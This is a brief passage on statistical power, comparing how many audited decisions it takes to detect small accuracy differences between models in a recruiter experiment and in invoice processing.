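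Reliably detecting a one-point difference in accuracy at around 75%, the gap between the two groups of recruiters, takes about 30,000 decisions per model, and more if some people are much better than others. The recruiter experiment had about 1,300 per group. Distinguishing accepted accuracies of 96% and 99% takes only a little over 400 audited cases per model, and a firm that processes thousands of invoices could audit that many.
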